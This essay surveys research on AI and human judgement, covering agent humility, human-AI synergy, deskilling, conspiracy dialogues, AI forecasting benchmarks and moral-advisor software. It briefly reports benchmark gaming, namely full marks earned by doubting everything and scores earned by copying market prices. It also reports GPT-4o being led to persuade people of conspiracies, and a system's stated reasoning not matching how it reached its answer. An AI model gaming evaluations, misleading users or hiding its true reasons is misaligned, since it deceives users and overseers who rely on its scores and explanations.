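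Most of the agents differed in both their model and the software around it, so nobody can tell which was responsible for these results. Human annotators agreed with one another on only 76 per cent of the Identify judgements. Escalate also excludes right answers, so an agent could get full marks by doubting everything it said.

### Does wisdom come with capability?

In Warwick Business School's release, Sam Johnson compares AI to a child genius and says nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, however clever the child. The comparison depends on the idea that intelligence is possible without wisdom, but children usually grow wiser without a special programme, and AI systems might too.

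There is some evidence that language models recognize the limits of their knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But in *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues gave models questions that had no answer or lacked essential information, and found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. The results of Sun and colleagues also suggest that an agent can be accurate without being humble.

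These findings fit together if we separate an ability from the habit of using it. Noticing a conflict seems to depend partly on general capability. Telling the user about it depends more on what developers reward, which would explain why one short instruction changed the agents' behaviour so much. If so, some of wisdom will come with better models and some will have to be trained separately. But the evidence covers only humility about facts, and doesn't show whether a more capable model gets better at balancing the interests of people who want different things.

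Separate training needn't be expensive. Gabriel Recchia's entry in the competition proposed datasets for skills such as detecting errors and recognising misleading statements, which people outside the large AI companies could build. Nguyen liked the idea but noted that Recchia hadn't shown that more data helps with wisdom. An essay by Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed strengthening a form of deduction that they considered essential to philosophy. Nguyen guessed that success would advance dangerous capabilities too much for the gain to philosophy to justify it.

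### The argument against wise AI

Oscar Delaney's runner-up essay, *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, rests on three premises, according to the summary AI Impacts published. First, wisdom depends more on intuition than on careful reasoning, since otherwise it would just be another name for rationality. Second, intuitions, even wise ones, are easy to communicate but hard to justify, so other people have to take them on faith. Third, when AI systems first match people across most intellectual work, it will be very important that a human can check the reasons for any action they propose. Delaney concludes that developers should prefer smart systems that reason carefully to inscrutable ones that offer bits of wisdom.

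The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most replies concern the claim about intuition. Johnson and colleagues would reject that claim, because a system could openly practise and explain the skills on their list, such as admitting ignorance and seeking other perspectives. Manley also thinks sound reasoning that others can follow is central to any wisdom worth wanting. Delaney admits he may be unfairly changing the standard. Nguyen wished he had asked which properties people value in wisdom and whether AI could have those without the mystery.

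Another difficulty is that the careful-looking steps a system writes out may not be the ones that produced its answer. A minister can still check whether the written reasons support closing the schools, but she can't tell from them whether something else led the system to recommend it. The kind of checking Delaney wants therefore takes more than a system that shows its working.

Even sound reasoning eventually reaches a claim that nobody can derive, such as how much a year of school matters compared with a life. One answer is to leave those claims to people. The machine would work out what follows from each possible weighting, and the minister would choose by her own moral intuitions. Her intuitions are no easier to justify than a machine's, and they may be worse. But colleagues can argue with her and voters can remove her, while a machine's intuitions could spread to every ministry that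 used it.

Johnson and colleagues accept that trying to build wise AI would add risks if the alternative were to halt all progress. But because companies are advancing capabilities rapidly anyway, they think the attempt is clearly better than carrying on without wise metacognition. This argument leaves out the possibility that the attempt could partly succeed, producing systems that sound humble and balanced enough to win trust they don't deserve. It also leaves out a third option, which Manley favours, of building wisdom tools such as a map of the arguments in a debate. He expects these tools to do more for alignment than wise machines would, with the possible exception of systems trained to reason about human values in steps that people can follow.

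## Do people judge better with an AI assistant?

Manley prefers wisdom tools to wise machines, assuming that software can improve people's judgement without taking it over. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on whether working with an AI assistant helps people, but only on tasks whose results could be scored.

### Tools for personal decisions

In early 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series of proposals for AI tools with uses ranging from forecasting to negotiation. The part about individual decisions, *Design Sketches* (2026), describes five tools. Recommender systems would choose articles and videos based on what users still consider worthwhile days later, rather than what keeps them scrolling. Learning systems would plan a course around the gaps in someone's knowledge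 and fit short lessons into their day. Briefing systems would prepare people for a decision, "guardian angels" would warn them before they did something they might regret, and a coach would help them reflect on what they want.

Suppose the health minister must decide by morning whether to close the schools, and she asks the system for a briefing. It first asks what matters to her, then reads her email, the ministry's files and published research. It looks for earlier epidemics in which governments closed schools, works out who would gain or lose, and estimates the results of each option over weeks and years. It also suggests new options and looks for their weak points. The minister had considered closing every school or none, and the system suggests closing them all but keeping the kitchens open. Then it checks for gaps in the evidence and finds that the death rate covers only hospital patients.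 A blood survey in one town could fill that gap in ten days, so the system adds the option of waiting for the results.

The minister receives a page showing the best options, what each would sacrifice, and the system's confidence estimate for each point. She halves the assumed death rate and reruns the analysis. If closing every school looks best only at the higher rate, she knows that her decision depends on a number nobody has measured properly, and she still has to choose between waiting and acting.

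At midnight she writes a furious email to the regional doctor whose figures contradict the ministry's. An AI guardian angel could notice the hour and the tone, ask whether she wants to wait until morning, and offer a calmer draft. This might keep her from losing the one person telling her the model is wrong.

Forethought calls these sketches a rough research note. It expects briefings to be technically difficult because the information that matters is often hard to put into words, and because language models do worse as a situation becomes more unusual and more dependent on its details. Forethought also worries that the people who would gain most from reflection, including leaders in governments and AI companies, may be the least willing to try it. It accepts that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but thinks it is generally better if they decide well by their own standards.

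### Two tests of a person working with AI

An AI assistant provides augmentation if people do better with it than without it. It provides synergy if the person and the AI together do better than either could alone. An assistant that provides augmentation without synergy still helps its user, but the AI alone would do at least as well on that task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most researchers had tested modern language models. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If M stands for an average score and s for the spread, the two comparisons are roughly:

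- augmentation: (M of the pair − M of the person) / s
- synergy: (M of the pair − M of the person or the AI, whichever is higher) / s

On average, people did better with AI than without it (augmentation of 0.64), but the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy of −0.23).

The average combines tasks with very different results. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, synergy averaged 0.46 when the person was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was.

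This predicts trouble as AI improves, and newer evidence fits the prediction. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's update in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53, which means that the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. Their average synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 after the researchers removed unusual results.

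AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those available in 2026.

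Failing the synergy test gives the minister a reason to defer to the AI in some parts of her job. If the AI predicts hospital admissions better than she does, she will probably make the forecast worse by adjusting it. But the test can't show whether she should defer to the AI on closing the schools, because that decision has no right answer to score. Augmentation also matters more wherever the law or public opinion requires a person to decide.

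### Do users know how well they are doing?

An AI assistant can improve people's answers without making them better at judging whether those answers are right. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later renamed *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans twenty logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once per problem. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for a large group who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. When asked afterwards how many they had got right, they guessed 16.5 on average.

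The follow-up by Fernandes and colleagues doesn't support the conclusion that AI makes people overconfident. They recruited new participants, gave AI to only some of them, and offered a small bonus for an accurate guess. They analysed data from 452 people.

| | Problems solved, out of 20 | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

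People with AI solved more problems and knew that they had, but they overestimated their scores by as much as people without it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, but only 5 of the 250 with it. Still, the later title seems accurate, since AI improved people's performance without changing how well they judged it.

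Participants' confidence in single answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. In the original experiment, they rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated themselves slightly more. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users asked only one question per problem, and that many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. Using an assistant this way gives people very few chances to notice a mistake.

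### What remains when the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of three ways to practise mathematics, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. Some pupils used only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. There were four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and they covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum.

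KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48 per cent more problems than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127 per cent more. When everyone then took a test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those pupils. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a crutch.

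Because the trial assigned the versions at random, it is good evidence that unrestricted access caused the lower scores at this school. It is weaker evidence about adults, other subjects or years of use. It also gives little support to the claim that a well-designed tutor makes people better at mathematics. GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but the large gains students made with it in practice did not carry over to the test.

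Other AI tutors have done better. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which university physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. In a trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI's messages before pupils saw them and approved the vast majority without changes. The trial reported immediate success but did not measure longer-term learning.

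### Critical thinking at work

Evidence from workplaces is thinner. In the best-known survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically. The survey cannot show that AI reduced anyone's thinking, because people may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought, and their reports about their own thinking may be wrong.

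Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. When working without AI, the doctors detected growths in about 28 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in about 22 per cent afterwards. The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But nobody assigned AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain the drop.

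Two experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some management consultants GPT-4 for a business problem, chosen as one that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. They had the evidence needed to reject its advice, so their judgement failed while they were using it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those randomly assigned an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without one.

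Experiments support the conclusion that people can fail to learn a skill when AI does the part they needed to practise. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) goes further and reports that heavy or unreflective AI use erodes people's ability to monitor their own thinking. But in *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) describe most research on handing thinking over to AI as theoretical or correlational. It is still uncertain whether experienced people lose judgement they already have, and that question matters more for ministers.

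### When a conversation corrects a false belief

The most encouraging evidence concerns conspiracy theories, which believers were thought to be unable to give up. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then discussed the theory with some of them for three rounds and responded to that evidence. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic.

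Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. Roughly a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory was probably true. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly, which suggests that some people learned more than facts about one event. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and rated over 99 per cent of them true.

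Later experiments suggest that this worked because people responded to the arguments, and not just to the authority of a machine. The same three researchers found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. An assistant has an advantage here because few human experts have the patience or knowledge to answer every detail of a stranger's theory.

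The method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against it with others. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, so truth gave the opposing case an advantage only with that instruction.

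People can also come to hold a truer belief without getting better at judging the next claim. Rani and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people who discussed news items with an AI over a month. The participants judged the items better with the AI's help, but by the end they were worse at judging new ones alone than at the start. With so few people, this is weak evidence, though it resembles what happened in the Turkish school.

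### Designs that strengthen judgement

These tools differ most clearly in who does the part of the work that needs practice. GPT Base would solve a problem for a pupil, while GPT Tutor left the pupil to finish it. By the same reasoning, a briefing system could collect precedents and check figures for the minister but let her rank the options before it showed its own ranking. In the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison is across separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

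Some direct evidence supports having people make a decision before they see an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting the advice. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when the AI simply gave its recommendation with an explanation.

An assistant can also show users how much they rely on it while leaving every answer available. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned 704 people to different ways of practising fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. They also raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by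 about 50 per cent, which would turn a 60 per cent chance of getting a question right into about 69 per cent. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect. The messages seem a promising model for wisdom tools because they improve metacognition directly, though the test came soon afterwards and fraction problems have right answers, unlike many questions that call for wisdom.

An assistant's restraint has to last through a whole conversation. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested eleven models as tutors, mostly fairly small models that anyone can download. The rate of teaching failures rose from 18 per cent in single replies to 78 per cent in longer exchanges. A tired minister who keeps asking what to do would put the same pressure on a briefing system.

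Guidance can also go too far. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers discourages weaker learners, and that people get round the restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. In an emergency, the minister may need a number immediately and have no reason to learn how to calculate it. She can reasonably hand over work that she doesn't need to understand or check, but not the thinking that would let her recognise a bad recommendation.

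Developers who measure only satisfaction will struggle to learn which designs work. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that smooth conversation and instant answers may likewise win high ratings from students while reducing what they learn. Forethought's proposal to ask users later what they endorse would help, but people who misjudge their own performance may endorse the wrong tool even after a month. Developers would also need to take the assistant away occasionally and test how well users decide without it.

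## Can AI improve foresight?

Foresight is easier to test than most other parts of judgement, because neither people nor AI systems can look up the answer to a question about next month, and everyone can see who was right when the month is over. The health minister's choice about the schools has no answer that can be checked this way, but it depends partly on what will happen if she acts, and AI systems have become good at some questions of that kind.

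### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose the minister asks whether the epidemic is getting out of hand. People would disagree about what that means, so nobody could score an answer. The automated forecaster that Forethought sketches therefore starts by rewriting a vague question as several that will resolve, meaning that a named source will show the answer by a fixed date. One might be "Will the ministry report more than 2,000 hospital admissions for the last week of November?" The system should also tell her what this question leaves out, such as people who are ill at home.

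Next it looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If admissions passed 2,000 in 12 of 20 comparable outbreaks, the forecast starts at 60 per cent. A person or a program has to choose which outbreaks count as comparable, and influenza outbreaks may give a different rate from coronavirus outbreaks. The system then searches for news of how this case differs and adjusts the forecast.

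The most accurate systems repeat much of this work and combine the results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described one built by Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant material. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final number. A simpler method is to take the median. If five forecasts are 62, 70, 74, 78 and 91 per cent, the median is 74 per cent, and a forecast from a model that misread one article has little effect on the result.

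The last step is calibration. If events that the system rated at 74 per cent have happened 80 per cent of the time, its forecasts are too cautious. A common correction turns a forecast p into a new forecast p′ using two constants, a and b, fitted to past results:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

With a = 1.3 and b = 0, a forecast of 74 per cent becomes 80 per cent. The correction helps only if new questions resemble the old ones.

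Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7 per cent after five. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a preventive spray against a mild illness, and that a real fall might be hard to demonstrate because the United States doesn't routinely count colds.

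People still design AI forecasting systems, and *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes the work they put into research, reasoning and evaluation. But users don't need to know how to do that work. Hanania reports in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, now offers Autocast, a tool that forecasts nearly any question someone types in.

### Scoring a forecast

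Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the system gives 80 per cent and admissions pass 2,000, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

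The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p scores q(1 − q) + (p − q)² on average. The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. When q is 0.8, a forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 80 per cent averages 0.16 by saying so, and 0.20 by saying either 60 or 100 per cent. A single score therefore means little, and forecasters who answered different questions can't be compared directly, because some questions are much easier than others.

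### How AI compares with people

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and the general public, as Epoch AI explains. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the rest from databases of share prices, armed conflicts and the like. The public's median forecast once ranked second only to the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd.

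In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that is no longer updated. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

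Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, so a system can do well by copying the price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, none reliably beat the price after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, and neither did the superforecasters' median. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of independent foresight than it sounds.

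Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which a team of its Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each contest. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

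| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen,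 compares such results to exhibition matches.

Together, the contests suggest that the best AI systems are ahead of the public and about level with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, though many of those forecasters already use AI for research. AI's cost advantage is clearer. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a minister could afford to ask about every region every week. But hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, according to one company founder in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

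### Forecasting with an AI assistant

An accurate AI model doesn't necessarily make its users accurate. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which analysed forecasts from 991 people. In November 2023 they answered six questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that would not make forecasts.

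Errors were 24 per cent smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28 per cent smaller with the bad one. This is surprising because the bad assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. On the question about migrants, it forecast almost six times the true number. Much of the surprising result comes from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which some participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the bad one by 29 per cent. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

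They suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may have helped people even when the advice was poor. That would be encouraging for wisdom tools, but the experiment can't show it, because the groups used models that differed in strength as well as in what they would discuss. The experiment also had no group without AI and didn't test whether participants forecast better on their own afterwards.

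*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a pilot study, suggests that averages hide large differences between users. Ming analysed forecasts by 77 people in Berkeley on live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and grouped the participants who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Average Brier score |
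|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who explored the question with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than without it. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than someone who says 50 per cent every time. Ming thinks they used the model to reinforce their opinions instead of challenging them. The nine best users scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives, which overlap with the skills Johnson and colleagues count as wise metacognition.

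Groups of nine are very small, and Ming sorted people into them after the fact, so the way they used AI may not have caused the difference. Ming also had to exclude a participant with a negative Brier score. A Brier score is an average of squares and can't be negative, so the data may contain other errors. In a side experiment, 30 people worked with a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Slightly more of them explored the questions properly, but they rated the experience only 1 or 2 out of 10.

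It is also uncertain how long people will be able to improve on AI forecasts. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three investors and a range of models to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise more money. The best model put about 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, and the best human about 60 per cent. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where a human partner improved a computer's play for about ten years before computers became much stronger than people. If forecasting follows the same pattern, the minister will contribute mainly by choosing which questions to ask.

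### Simulated futures

The minister may know that an event is 80 per cent likely without knowing how to make it less likely. To work that out, organisations use scenario planning, in which people work through several ways that events could unfold. This usually takes expensive workshops, and Forethought proposes automating the process.

The minister would describe the situation and her plan, such as reopening the schools one region at a time. The system prompts her for missing details, such as whether teachers will have masks, or treats them as variables. It identifies and researches the main actors, then uses language models to play the teachers' union, parents, regional doctors and the opposition. At each step of the simulation, these actors choose what to do, and another model, the "game master", estimates the combined effect of their choices and the virus.

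After running this hundreds of times, the system might find that most of the bad runs include a teachers' strike in the second week. The minister could then ask what happens if she meets the union first. Forethought argues that a tool like this could be useful even without strong evidence that it predicts well, because it would get people to consider possibilities they had missed.

The statistics are harder to defend. If the schools close again in 340 of 500 runs, the system could report a 68 per cent chance, with a standard error of about two percentage points. That error measures only how much the figure would vary if someone repeated the 500 runs. If the game master overestimates how long parents will follow the rules, it will probably do so in every run, and increasing the number to 5,000 would shrink the standard error without correcting the mistake.

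### Working out what is happening now

Foresight also depends on knowing the present. Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available information. Journalists and intelligence agencies do this slowly, by hand. Forethought imagines a system that keeps a database of facts and tentative conclusions about organisations and people. When a user selects a claim in a news story, the system compares it with the database and summarises the likely motives behind it.

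If a neighbouring government announced that its outbreak was over, a minister could ask an AI system for possible explanations. The system might find that the country's hospitals were still advertising for emergency nurses and that its tourist season was about to begin. It would then set out the evidence for each explanation, including that the announcement was true, premature or dishonest.

AI forecasters already do some of this research. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Inferring motives is harder, because a language model can produce a plausible theory about almost anyone. The most important facts are also often private, and Forethought expects governments and companies to publish more selectively once they know such systems are reading. Forethought suggests testing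 theories by turning them into forecasts. For example, if the announcement was honest, the neighbour should stop hiring emergency nurses within a month, and the minister can check whether it does.

### What backtesting can repair

Forethought also raises an objection to its own proposal. If a system writes scenarios about 2030, nobody can tell before 2030 whether they were informative. The usual substitute for waiting is backtesting, in which developers give a system only the information available before a past date and compare its predictions with what happened. They can then wipe its memory, change the instructions and try again, which is impossible with a human forecaster.

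Backtesting can reveal consistent errors and show which kinds of question a system handles badly. For example, if simulated parents in twenty past epidemics followed the rules for twice as long as real parents did, the developer can correct the game master. But a model trained on later text may have learned the outcome, and telling it to forget is not a reliable fix. Web pages can also leak the outcome if they were changed after the date on them. Forethought suggests testing methods on models trained only on text from before a strict cut-off. This would prevent the most direct leaks, though an early cut-off leaves less text to learn from.

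Even a perfect backtest can't show what would have happened if a government had chosen differently, because history took only one course. Suppose a minister asks whether deaths will be higher if she closes the schools. The correct answer may be yes, because ministers close schools when an epidemic is already getting worse. But she wants to know what effect closing them would have, which requires comparing the same epidemic with schools closed and with schools open.

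Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see what difference it makes. They can then score AI predictions about causes against the results. The method may show whether AI systems confuse causes with warning signs, though countries don't have fixed rules as the game does. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions.

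### Events without precedent

Forethought acknowledges that base rates are least helpful for some of the most important questions. One reason for optimism is that new events often have familiar parts. Nobody has a base rate for a new virus, but hospitals have filled up and people have grown tired of restrictions before. A system that forecasts these parts well could be useful even if the event as a whole is new.

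Existing records are weak evidence that AI would forecast well over long horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far mostly have the shortest time horizons. Human forecasting skill may not carry over to long-term questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, despite their strong records, did about as well overall as subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament's main questions, about long-term dangers, remain open.

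Scientific discoveries offer a partial test, since each is new by definition. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared people with GPT-4o on 100 scientific developments, using the same evidence. People answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o about 53 per cent. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the gap may since have closed. Still, Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because starting from base rates works badly in a field that changes so fast. The FutureSearch answer about colds has a similar weakness. It described halving them as an extraordinarily high bar unless AI greatly speeds up the work, and there is no historical rate for estimating how likely such a speed-up is.

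The Brier score also makes errors about rare disasters hard to see. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5 per cent and a system estimates it at 0.1 per cent. By the formula above, the error raises the system's score by only (0.001 − 0.05)² on average, or about 0.002. That would hardly show on a leaderboard, but a minister would prepare very differently for a danger of 1 in 20 than for one of 1 in 1,000.

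Forethought suggests that a forecasting tool should warn users where its record is weak and point them to earlier signs of the event they ask about. If the minister fears a strain that escapes the vaccine, the system could forecast how many vaccinated nurses will fall ill this month. She would soon learn whether that forecast was accurate, perhaps while there was still time to order a new vaccine. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of and that develop slowly enough to show early signs.

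## Can AI help people think about right and wrong?

The health minister can learn from a good forecast what will probably happen if she acts, but she still has to decide whether acting would be right. Suppose tests trace a third of a town's new infections to one hostel for foreign workers. If she publishes the address, people who have been there will know to get tested. But last year a mob attacked another hostel after a rumour about disease, and the residents of this one beg her to keep the address secret.

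Years before most people had used a language model, philosophers designed software to help with moral decisions. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the moral thinking they leave to the user.

### Software that applies the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that works out what a user's own values imply. The user states her values, or the software infers them from her answers about a series of cases. It then gathers the facts relevant to those values and ranks the options by how well they fit them.

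The artificial advisor is modeled on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge that the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. This judge knows every non-moral fact, can picture all the facts at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would judge an act without reference to anyone's personal outlook, whereas the artificial advisor tells users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles.

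The minister might tell the advisor that everyone's life counts equally and that a government must not expose people to violence. The advisor looks up how often attacks followed earlier announcements and estimates how many infections an announcement would prevent. It ranks publishing the address last, and its top option is one she hadn't considered, which is to send testing teams to every building in the district without saying which one caused concern.

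If she had told the advisor only to save as many lives as possible, it might have recommended publishing, and she might have been appalled. Giubilini and Savulescu think such clashes are useful because they push people to adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. In their example, an advisor tells a utilitarian, who wants to do the most good for everyone impartially, to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third instead, or he might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

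The minister would also have to consider that the advisor may have misunderstood her. As *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out, people's values often change, and people don't always recognise the values they hold.

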